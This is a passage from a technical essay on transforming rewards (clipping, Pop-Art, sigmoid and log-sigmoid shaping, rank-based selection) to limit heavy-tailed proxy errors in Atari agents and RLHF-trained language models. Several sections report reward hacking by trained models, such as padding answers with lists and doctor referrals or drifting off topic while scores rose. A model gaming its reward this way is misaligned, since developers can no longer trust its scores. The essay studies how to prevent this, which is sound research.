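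The reward was the change in the game's score, but during training the researchers replaced every positive change with 1 and every negative one with −1. For whole-number changes, this is the same as clipping to between −1 and 1. They then evaluated the agent on the unmodified games. In the notation above, g is the clip and V is the actual score, so the training reward and the true value are on different scales.

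"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" clips rewards because scores vary greatly between games. Clipping limits the size of the updates to the network, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. This reason is unrelated to Goodhart's law. The paper acknowledges that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can't tell rewards of different sizes apart.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) demonstrates the numerical problem with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simple game called Catch. A2C scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but only 0.002 after the researchers multiplied every reward by 1,000. The multiplication doesn't affect which policy is best, but it prevented the algorithm from finding a good one.

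### How clipping changed the agents' play

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth at most 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. After clipping, each earns a reward of 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping makes an agent maximize how often it gets rewards instead of their sum, much like the trader that counts its losses.

Pop-Art is an alternative algorithm that keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the totals that the network learns to predict. It subtracts the mean from each target and divides by the standard deviation, so the network learns from numbers of moderate size. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to game points, stay the same.

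This also limits the largest targets, but without a fixed ceiling. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, no normalized target can exceed 100 in size, because a very large target also increases the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by. Subtracting and dividing are linear operations, so they preserve the order of the average totals, and the best policy stays the same.

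van Hasselt and colleagues compared agents with clipping and with Pop-Art on 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Time Pilot went the other way. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and in the long run this safer strategy scored more.

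The researchers attribute this to both agents discounting future rewards so heavily that only the next dozen or so seconds mattered. The unclipped training objective was therefore also an imperfect proxy for the final score. In Time Pilot, the error from clipping seems to have partly offset the error from discounting, though this was unplanned.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4% in its favor and the mean difference was 34%, with large gains on some games and large losses on others. These percentages use human-normalized scores, another choice of h, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. With the random and average human scores that Pohlen and colleagues list, an extra point in Bowling raises the normalized score about 54 times as much as an extra point in Ms. Pac-Man.

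### Transforming the total instead of each reward

Bowling is also the clearest example of the harm that clipping can do. In a simplified version with a single throw, as Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, explain, every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal after clipping. They left the rewards alone and applied a function to the predicted total instead:

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

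The function h turns a total of 100 into about 10 and a total of 10,000 into 199. To build a training target, the algorithm converts the prediction for the next state back to game points, discounts it, adds the new reward and applies h again. The network therefore only has to learn moderate numbers, while the rewards keep their relative sizes in points.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that this transformation leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the game is deterministic. Each action then leads to a single total, and since h is increasing, the action with the highest total also has the highest transformed total. When results are random, the network learns an average of transformed totals, and the order of the actions can change.

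For policy B's payoffs above, the average of h is 4.45, which converts back to about 26 points. An agent trained this way would therefore prefer a certain 30 points to policy B, even though policy B averages 100.9. The proof that the method settles on a single answer in random environments requires a discount factor below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999. The researchers left that question for future work.

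The Atari 2600 is deterministic, so this problem matters less there than it would in a stock market. Their best agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. In Bowling it scored 211, compared with 161 for the average human, 35 for random play, and 30 for Rainbow, an earlier agent that used clipped rewards. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the new agent also learned from human demonstrations and planned further ahead. In a separate test on six games, however, removing only the transformation made its performance significantly worse.

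Which agent is better also depends on how one combines the scores from different games. With a smaller network, the new agent beat the average human on 39 games, while Ape-X DQN, the agent it was based on, did so on 31. But Ape-X DQN had the higher mean normalized score, 1,770% against 1,536%, because its best scores were more extreme. Counting the games above human level caps how much each game can contribute, which the mean does not do.

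### What later agents do

Several methods are used instead of clipping, but none has replaced it completely. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the transformation by Pohlen and colleagues as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, including in Agent57, then the best agent. *First return, then explore* (2020) instead multiplies each game's rewards by a constant so that predicted totals are about the same size in every game. DreamerV3, as described earlier, learns with compressed numbers but averages rewards in their original units, which avoids the trouble with random results.

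Clipping is still used, although *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) notes that many researchers now consider the Atari benchmark saturated. The paper describes clipped rewards as only partially observable, since rewards of 1 and 1,000 look identical to the agent even if they result from very different situations. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trained its agent on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reported raw game scores, as was done in 2013. *AtariBench* (2026), which compares such specialized agents with general models that process images and text, also scores them on unclipped rewards.

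### When the true value levels off

Clipping Atari rewards is defensible because it often works. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, and in its comparison clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent to play all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110% of the human level with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, the figures were about 60% and close to zero. Clipping therefore raised the median score even when Pop-Art was already keeping the numbers manageable.

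A more fundamental defense of clipping is that if the true value itself has an upper limit, the unclipped score is the one with the large errors, and clipping can correct them. Suppose a charity delivers U vaccine doses to each village of 1,000 people, and each person needs one dose. Doses beyond the first 1,000 do no additional good, so the true value in doses is min(U, 1,000). If U is occasionally enormous, the raw score has a heavy-tailed error, all of it overestimation. Clipping the score at 1,000 removes this error completely.

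The ceiling has to match the point where the true value levels off. Clipping at 100 would underestimate a full delivery by 900 doses and give the charity no reason to vaccinate the rest of the village. Clipping at 3,000 would allow overestimates of up to 2,000 doses and reward useless deliveries. If the villages differ in size, each needs its own ceiling.

Designers can find out whether they have this kind of goal by choosing between policies A and B. If their goal were profit in dollars, they would presumably take the one-in-ten chance of 1,000 over a certain 10. If anything beyond 10 were useless to them, they would take the certain 10. They should decide which kind of goal they have before looking at the tails of any error, because choosing h to match a convenient g can make almost any score seem accurate.

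Even a ceiling that matches the true value can't correct false measurements. If a clerk records 5,000 doses for a village that received none, the clipped score is 1,000, the same as for a village where everyone was vaccinated.

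## Saturating rewards in language-model training

Deciding what score makes a chat answer good enough is much harder than deciding how many vaccine doses would be useful in a village, which a charity can do by counting the people. Two research groups have trained language models on rewards that flatten out at high scores. Both decided where the flat part should begin by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt.

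### What a reward model's scores mean

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it until its scores make people's recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, mentioned earlier:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(U(y₁) − U(y₂)).

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still describes this as the standard objective. If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either. A difference of 2.2 means 90% prefer the higher-scoring answer, 4.6 means 99%, and 6.9 means 99.9%.

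Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. The effect of clipping or squashing a score therefore depends on the prompt's zero point.

Even the differences between scores don't measure how much better one answer is than another. An answer that avoids a spelling mistake and one that recognizes a serious illness can both score 4.6 points above their alternatives. If people choose the same answer every time, the fit keeps improving as the two scores move apart, so the data put no upper limit on the gap.

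### A reward for being good enough

Any increasing function of the score ranks the answers in the same order. To choose among these functions, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a goal. They want the trained model to write what the base policy would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y should then be proportional to π₀(y) · P(good | y). To make the strength of the optimization adjustable, they raise the second factor to the power 1/β, which gives

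π₀(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

The penalized optimum for a reward r is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The two expressions are the same if r(y) = log P(good | y).

It remains to define "good". They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer with score U_ref. The Bradley–Terry model gives this a probability of σ(U − U_ref), so the reward is

log σ(U − U_ref).

Subtracting the reference score cancels whatever constant the reward model happens to add for that prompt.

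Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw score as the reward and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably detect it.

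This reward has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. Far below the reference, log σ(U − U_ref) is almost exactly U − U_ref, so a terrible answer loses about as much reward as it would with the raw score. The missing floor helps the stock-trading agent from earlier sections. If its reward is log σ(profit), the trade that usually gains $10 but loses $10,000 one time in a hundred has an average reward of about −100. The trade that always gains $5 has a reward of −0.007, so the agent chooses it. The agent would still get almost the same reward for gaining $10 as for gaining $10,000.

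The ceiling also limits how much more likely any answer can become. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by the reward model's estimated probability that the answer is good, then rescales. If that estimate averages one quarter over the base policy's answers, no answer can become more than four times as likely.

### The first experiments

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data (44,000 comparisons) and harmlessness data (42,000). They used half of each dataset to train a small reward model and the other half to train a version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For harmlessness, the reference answers were stock refusals such as "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th-percentile score of the base policy's answers to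 each prompt.

They trained models with a range of penalty strengths β and compared those that had diverged equally far from the base policy. This makes the comparison fair, since a flatter reward leads to less optimization at the same β. The transformed reward had a higher win rate at every level of KL divergence according to both judges, a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so it may share some of the smaller one's mistakes.

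Among the matched models, those trained with the transformed reward gave fewer answers with very high or very low scores. The models trained on raw scores had learned to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, both of which the reward model scored highly. These habits were much less common with the transformed reward.

Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it doesn't change the optimum. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) found that leaving out the reference term makes the estimated gradients less noisy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than no transformation.

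The logarithm also helps when there are several goals. Suppose one answer beats its references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another manages 99% and 45%. Their raw scores have the same sum. If the two judgments are independent, the transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good in both respects, and the first answer is 1.8 times as likely as the second to meet that standard. In the experiments, adding transformed rewards gave better results than a weighted sum of raw scores, even when the models stayed close to the base policy and there was little reward hacking to prevent.

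### The probability itself as the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and train on σ(U − U_ref). This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference, so they call the method Preference as Reward. They sample the references from the base policy, by default ten for each prompt, and average the ten probabilities to limit the damage from any one faulty reference score. If the reward model overrates one reference by 100 points, that reference contributes almost nothing to the average, but the other nine probabilities are unaffected.

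The three rewards create very different incentives. For β = 1, the table gives the factor by which an answer's weight in the penalized optimum grows when its chance of beating the reference improves.

| Chance of beating the reference | Raw score | log σ(U − U_ref) | σ(U − U_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 11 | 10 | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 50% | 9 | 5 | 1.49 |
| From 50% to 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
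| From 90% to 99% | 11 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The two transformed rewards are practically the same well above the reference. Well below it, the log-sigmoid behaves like the raw score, while the sigmoid barely rises when a terrible answer becomes a merely bad one. If all of a model's answers to some prompt are far worse than the reference, the sigmoid reward will be nearly flat and the model will learn slowly. Fu and colleagues avoid this by starting the policy as a copy of the base policy that writes the references, so most scores start close to U_ref, where the sigmoid is steepest.

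Their first principle is that a reward should be bounded, and their second is that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They support the first with a theorem about returns. The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the text, with each later reward discounted by a further factor of γ. If every token's reward is below 1 in size, the return can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in size, so it lies in an interval of width 2/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². PPO trains a critic to predict returns, which is easier when they vary less.

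The bound is extremely loose. With γ = 0.999, as in the experiments, it allows a variance of one million. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished text. Without the KL penalty, the return is therefore a single discounted number between 0 and 1, and its variance is at most 1/4. The KL penalty on each token has no fixed limit, so the theorem also requires the penalty coefficient to be small enough, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

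The theorem doesn't involve the true value V, so a reward that gave 1 to every harmful answer and 0 to every helpful one would also satisfy it.

### A comparison of shaped rewards

Fu and colleagues compared these rewards by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Their reward model gave the higher score to the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the prompts, they used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each trained model with the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below adjust for answer length. The last column is the average score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

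| Reward | Formula | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | U | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized | (U − mean)/SD | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Running clip | U clipped to mean ± SD | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Min–max | (U − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(U − U_ref) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | σ(U − U_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The mean, standard deviation (SD), minimum and maximum are running statistics, updated during training. For the log-sigmoid, the reference is again the score that 15% of the base policy's answers exceed.

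A win rate of 0.1% means training destroyed the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model trained on the unshaped score wrote about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. When another such model, on a different dataset, was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it described Caribbean beaches at length.

These figures describe the models at the end of training, when the damage was complete. Fu and colleagues say the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. During a second pass through the prompts, the min–max model got worse but the sigmoid model did not.

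Different methods of comparison may explain why the log-sigmoid's low result seems to conflict with the earlier experiments. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues matched models by KL divergence, whereas this table compares rewards at a single penalty coefficient, 0.005, which favors flatter rewards. Three points above the reference, the sigmoid's slope is 0.045, so a coefficient of 0.005 restrains the policy there as much as a coefficient of 0.11 would with the raw score. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score improved the win rate. Some of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty.

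### Why the running clip failed

The running clip keeps every reward within one standard deviation of the running mean, yet it did no better than the unshaped score. Its limits move with the policy, so no fixed ceiling applies across the whole training run. If scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling starts at 1. It rises to about 6 when training has raised the mean to 5, and to about 51 when the mean reaches 50.

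Fu and colleagues found that using a fixed ceiling instead, such as min(U, 5), reduced reward hacking, and that lower ceilings reduced it more. This is direct evidence that a real bound can help, and it is consistent with the earlier argument that a ceiling is useful if ordinary good answers can reach it.

Min–max scaling also uses running statistics, but it keeps the reward between 0 and 1. When the policy finds a new highest score, the range widens and each point of score adds less to the reward. If the scores so far range from −5 to 15, each point adds only 0.05, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 has the same effect as 0.1 would with the raw score. Finding higher scores therefore strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Standardizing does this only if the spread of scores grows, and it doesn't bound the reward.

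Where the reward flattens also matters. Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped functions, and centering them on reference scores always improved the win rate. A single reference per prompt was about as good as ten, while a sigmoid with no reference was much worse. With a steeper sigmoid centered three points above the reference, the model learned slowly at first because its rewards were nearly flat, and it began to hack the reward later in training.

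Even the sigmoid reward's success probably depends on stopping training early. As explained earlier, the optimum for a sigmoid reward favors answers with scores above roughly log(1/β). With β = 0.005, this is 5.3 points above the reference, where the reward model predicts a 99.5% chance of beating the reference. But Fu and colleagues found that these predictions matched the judged win rate only up to about 80%, or 1.4 points above the reference. The exact optimum therefore lies well inside the region where they found the reward model unreliable. The sigmoid's small gradient in that region slows the policy's movement into it but doesn't reverse it.

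### Reward hacking and training collapse

Fu and colleagues then trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO and the unshaped score, Gemma2-2B's score kept rising while its win rate gradually fell, as Goodhart's law would predict. Gemma2-9B's score also rose at first while its win rate fell, but then the score collapsed and the win rate dropped to zero. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed similarly. The sigmoid prevented these failures. Qwen3-4B-Base did not fail this way with the unshaped score, and the sigmoid helped it little.

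A collapse in which score and quality fall together isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because a policy that no longer gets high scores can't be exploiting errors in them. Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to an unstable critic. Very large rewards make returns hard to predict, so the critic makes large errors, and these cause drastic policy updates. Bounding the reward can prevent this even if the scores contain no error. The first Atari agents clipped their rewards for much the same reason.

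The pattern was similar with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic. Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40% with the unshaped reward but stayed near 74% with the sigmoid. Gemma2-9B again collapsed without the sigmoid. The other two models were stable with either reward.

### Training without a critic

If the sigmoid works by stabilizing the critic, it should matter less for an algorithm without one, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls GRPO the mainstream choice. The original version, as described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly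 training encourages or discourages each answer.

With GRPO, the sigmoid indeed made less difference. Gemma2-2B was stable with or without it. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the unshaped score, but only to about 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%.

The small effect may also be due to the formula for the advantage. In a group of five, the size that Fu and colleagues used, no advantage can exceed 2. If four answers score 0 and the fifth scores a million, the fifth gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1. GRPO therefore already limits how much one enormous score can affect an update.

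The sigmoid can still change how the answers within a group compare. Suppose five answers score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 points above the reference. With raw scores, the 10-point answer has an advantage of 1.9 and the 3-point answer is slightly below zero. With the sigmoid, their advantages are 1.0 and 0.8, so the policy learns from all the better answers instead of mostly from the outlier.

However, dividing by the standard deviation also restores differences that the sigmoid removed. If five answers score 8, 9, 10, 11 and 20 points above the reference, their rewards after the sigmoid differ by less than 0.0004. After the division, the lowest has an advantage of −1.9 and the highest 0.8, as large as the advantages in any other group.

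Leaving out the division can cause the opposite problem. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generation, used a method that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide. With a sigmoid reward, the advantages shrank almost to zero and training stalled, so the researchers went back to raw scores and clipped the advantages instead. Their sigmoid wasn't centered on a reference score, which may have made the problem worse.

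### Independent tests

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used the sigmoid reward as a baseline for their own method in *GEOALIGN*. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on Anthropic's data, using a different reward model and judge. The sigmoid raised the average judged score from 0.835 to 0.849 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the larger one. On mathematics problems, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 39.8% to 39.3% and raised the larger model's from 54.8% to 55.0%.

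The mathematics results are probably due to chance. The reward there was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a sigmoid maps these to two other values. GRPO then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages as the original rewards.

The gains on dialogue are also hard to attribute to the sigmoid. The reward model's average score was 0.051 for the smaller model before this training and 0.084 after training on the unshaped reward. A sigmoid is almost a straight line over differences of a few hundredths, and GRPO cancels its slope by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, the sigmoid barely changed the training.

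They also deliberately corrupted some of the rewards in the dialogue task, giving a fraction of the below-average answers the highest score in their group and a fraction of the above-average answers the lowest. With 5% of the rewards corrupted, the sigmoid did slightly worse than unshaped training, and with 10% it did slightly better. These errors never exceed the range of scores in the group, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of enormous errors.

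Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested bounded rewards without training the language model, by using a reward to steer its choice of each token. They first assume that the reward model's score is the user's true utility. The best reward between 0 and B is then a step function that gives B to every answer scoring above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The best threshold equals the average utility that the steered model achieves with that reward. In practice, they smooth the step into a sigmoid.

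The table gives average scores for two ways of steering, on prompts from a dataset of Reddit discussions. The base model averages 2.95.

| Reward | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Fixed cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centered on the mean score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centered on the best threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The sigmoid centered on the mean resembles the one Fu and colleagues used, and it is only slightly better than no shaping. The sigmoid's center makes more difference than whether a sigmoid is used at all. But the scores in this table come from the same reward model used for steering, so they measure the proxy U. GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated answers from the best-threshold method better than or tied with those from the unshaped score in 67% of comparisons.

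### What a win rate leaves out

All of this evidence relies on other models to judge the answers. Fu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, by having two of them compare 200 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained model's answer 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with the judge on about 75% of the pairs and with each other on 78%, so the judge seems about as reliable as a person for ordinary answers.

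A win rate can't show large differences in true value, because each comparison is recorded only as a win, a loss or a tie. An answer that wins narrowly counts as much as one that saves the reader's life, and a dangerous losing answer counts the same as a dull one. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) reports two models that beat the same base model 87.0% and 86.8% of the time, although a reward model gave them average scores of −3.35 and −4.09.

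The sigmoid reward also estimates almost exactly what the win rate measures, the chance of beating an answer from the starting model. If the win rate is the measure of value, score and value are on the same bounded scale, and the error can't exceed 1. If designers want a model whose answers people usually prefer, this is the right scale, and the experiments are good evidence for the method. If they care about rare answers that do enormous good or harm, the error σ(U − U_ref) − V can still have heavy tails.

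The best transformation of the reward also depends on which win rate is being optimized. *InfAlign* (2024) found that transformations that were optimal for the ordinary win rate were suboptimal when developers sample four answers and keep the best.

None of these studies measured the tail of the error, and win rates on a few hundred prompts couldn't have revealed it. Fu and colleagues tracked their models on 256 test prompts. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a thousand prompts, a test of that size has only a 23% chance of including at least one such answer, which would count as a single loss no matter how bad it was.

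## Transformations that change the tail but keep the ranking

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards rank the answers to a prompt in the same order as the raw score, yet training on them produced very different models. This can happen because training averages rewards, and an average depends on their size. Some other methods use only the order of the scores, so a transformation that keeps the ranking can turn a heavy tail into a light one, or the reverse, without changing which outputs they select.

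### Selecting by rank

A function g is strictly increasing if a higher score always gives a higher transformed score. In that case g(U) exceeds g(t) exactly when U exceeds t. Both conditions pick out the same outputs, so

E[V | g(U) > g(t)] = E[V | U > t].

The same is true of best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The output with the highest U also has the highest g(U).

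Taking the logarithm of the score therefore gives no protection. Suppose the score has a power-law tail because of an independent error that meets the conditions of Theorem 5, so that strict selection brings the average true value back to the base policy's level. The logarithm of the score has an exponential tail, which is light, and a second logarithm makes the tail lighter still. Strict selection on either one still brings the average true value back to the base policy's level, because the ranking is unchanged.

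Theorem 6, in which a very thin-tailed error leads to unlimited true value, does not apply here because it also requires the error to be independent of the true value. On the logarithmic scale, the same error is larger for worse outputs. For example, adding 99 to an output worth 1 raises its logarithm by 4.6, while adding 99 to an output worth 50 raises it by only 1.1. Taking logarithms destroys independence when errors are added to the value, but creates it when errors multiply the value, as in the earlier example of house prices.

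### What the top of the ranking is worth

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the result of best-of-n sampling in terms of ranks alone. Let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes outputs that score higher than 99% of the others. If ties never occur, the average true value of the selected output is

∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

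The factor n · u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's quantile. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs 47% of the time, and with 1,000 draws it almost always does. A strictly increasing transformation doesn't change any output's quantile, so Q stays the same. Gui and colleagues prove that a larger n can lower the average true value only if Q decreases somewhere.

Q falls sharply in the illustration from earlier sections, where an output is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and one score in a hundred contains an independent error of at least 100. The bottom 89.1% of outputs score 0 and are worth 0. The next 9.9% score 5 and are worth 5. The top 1% have large errors and are worth about 0.5 on average. The first row of the table gives the average true value of the selected output when the score is left unchanged or put through any strictly increasing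 transformation.

| Score used for selection | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any strictly increasing g(U) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Clipped at 5, ties broken at random | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Clipped at 5, ties broken by U | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in 13 real reward models, using five tasks with checkable answers and 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code. With the reward model Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program picked at random. Kwa and colleagues had found that a Starling reward model of the same size gave light-tailed scores to ordinary text.

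The spread of the scores' upper tail, which a developer can measure without knowing any true values, was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. The correctness of the top-ranked answers in a separate half of the data predicted it almost perfectly. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy did nearly as well, so the evidence doesn't favor checking only the top-ranked answers. It suggests that the shape of the score distribution is a poor guide when a method uses only ranks.

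### Ties

Clipping is an increasing transformation but not strictly increasing, because it gives every output above the ceiling the same score. Selecting on a threshold below the ceiling gives the same outputs as before clipping. When several samples in best-of-n sampling reach the ceiling, they tie, and the tie-breaking rule can matter more than the score.

If a developer breaks ties at random, the average true value approaches the average for all base-policy outputs that reach the ceiling. Strong optimization with a KL penalty gives the same result. In the illustration, this average is about 4.6 with a ceiling of 5, however large n is. If the developer instead uses the original score to break ties, the ceiling has no effect, as the last row of the table shows.

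A better rule would use new information, such as a second score that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the first but independently. If the developer clips both scores at 5 and keeps only outputs that reach both ceilings, worthless outputs pass only when both scores are wrong, about once in 11,000 draws. The average true value of the kept outputs rises above 4.99. This result requires independent mistakes, which two reward models trained on similar data are unlikely to make.

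Ties can also be broken by accident. Many software functions return the first of several equal maxima. This choice is effectively random if the outputs are in the order the model generated them, but not if someone has sorted them by length. A sigmoid also creates ties when scores are so high that the computer rounds all their transformed values to 1.

### When to stop sampling

The transformation matters again if the scores also determine how many outputs to draw. Some methods keep sampling until the expected improvement no longer justifies another draw. That improvement is a difference between scores, so its size depends on g.

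Suppose the score U follows a power law with index 2 starting at 1, and each draw carries a penalty of 0.01. If the best score so far is m, another draw improves it by 1/m on average, so the developer should stop when m reaches 100. This takes 10,000 draws on average. If the developer maximizes log U instead, the expected improvement is 1/(2m²), so the developer should stop when m reaches about 7, which takes 50 draws on average. If the developer replaces each score with its quantile, the average falls to about 7 draws.

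Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) use quantiles in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* because raw scores are not comparable across prompts. They draw one batch of outputs, then decide whether a second is worth the extra computation and waiting time. If large scores tend to be errors, stopping sooner can protect the true value, even though the transformation preserves the ranking of outputs.

### Methods that average scores

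With a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each output by exp(g(U)/β), so the transformation g determines how much an extreme score counts. In the illustration, using the raw score as the reward gives no optimum at any β. With log(1 + U), the average true value reaches only about 1.2 at the best β. With the sigmoid and β = 0.1, it is 4.31. All three rewards rank the outputs identically, so picking the best of 25 outputs gives an average of 3.7 with each of them.

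A training objective can depend only on how a reward ranks outputs. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a language model to imitate best-of-n sampling, and its objective uses the reward only through the share of base-policy outputs that score lower. A strictly increasing transformation of the reward therefore leaves the objective unchanged. This share lies between 0 and 1 however heavy the reward's tail is, but it is still highest for outputs with very large errors.

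### Sub-Weibull scores and Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They made the tails of an ordinary reward heavier without changing the ranking, and compared a KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergence.

Their measure of tail weight is the sub-Weibull parameter θ. A score is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some scale K,

P(|U| ≥ x) ≤ 2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ).

Here θ is the exponent described earlier, which is 2 for tails like the normal distribution's and below 1 for heavy ones. A bounded score is sub-Weibull for every θ, because the definition only limits how heavy a tail can be.

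Zhang and colleagues replaced each reward r with sign(r) · |r|^κ, where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. The size of the new reward exceeds x when |r| exceeds x^(1/κ), so if r has θ = 2, the new reward has θ = 2/κ, which is 1/4 when κ = 8. The transformation is strictly increasing, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same answers for all four values of κ.

| Original reward | κ = 6 | κ = 8 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
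| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 729 | 6,561 | 59,049 |

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log E₀[(π/π₀)^α] / (α − 1).

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α rises. Raising the probability ratio to a power heavily penalizes increasing the probability of a very rare output.

Under a limit on Rényi divergence, the best policy drops every output whose score U is not above a threshold t, and weights the rest by (U − t)^(1/(α−1)). The size of the limit determines t. With α = 2, an output 1,000 points above the threshold gets 100 times the weight of one 10 points above it. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the ratio would be e^990.

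### The experiment

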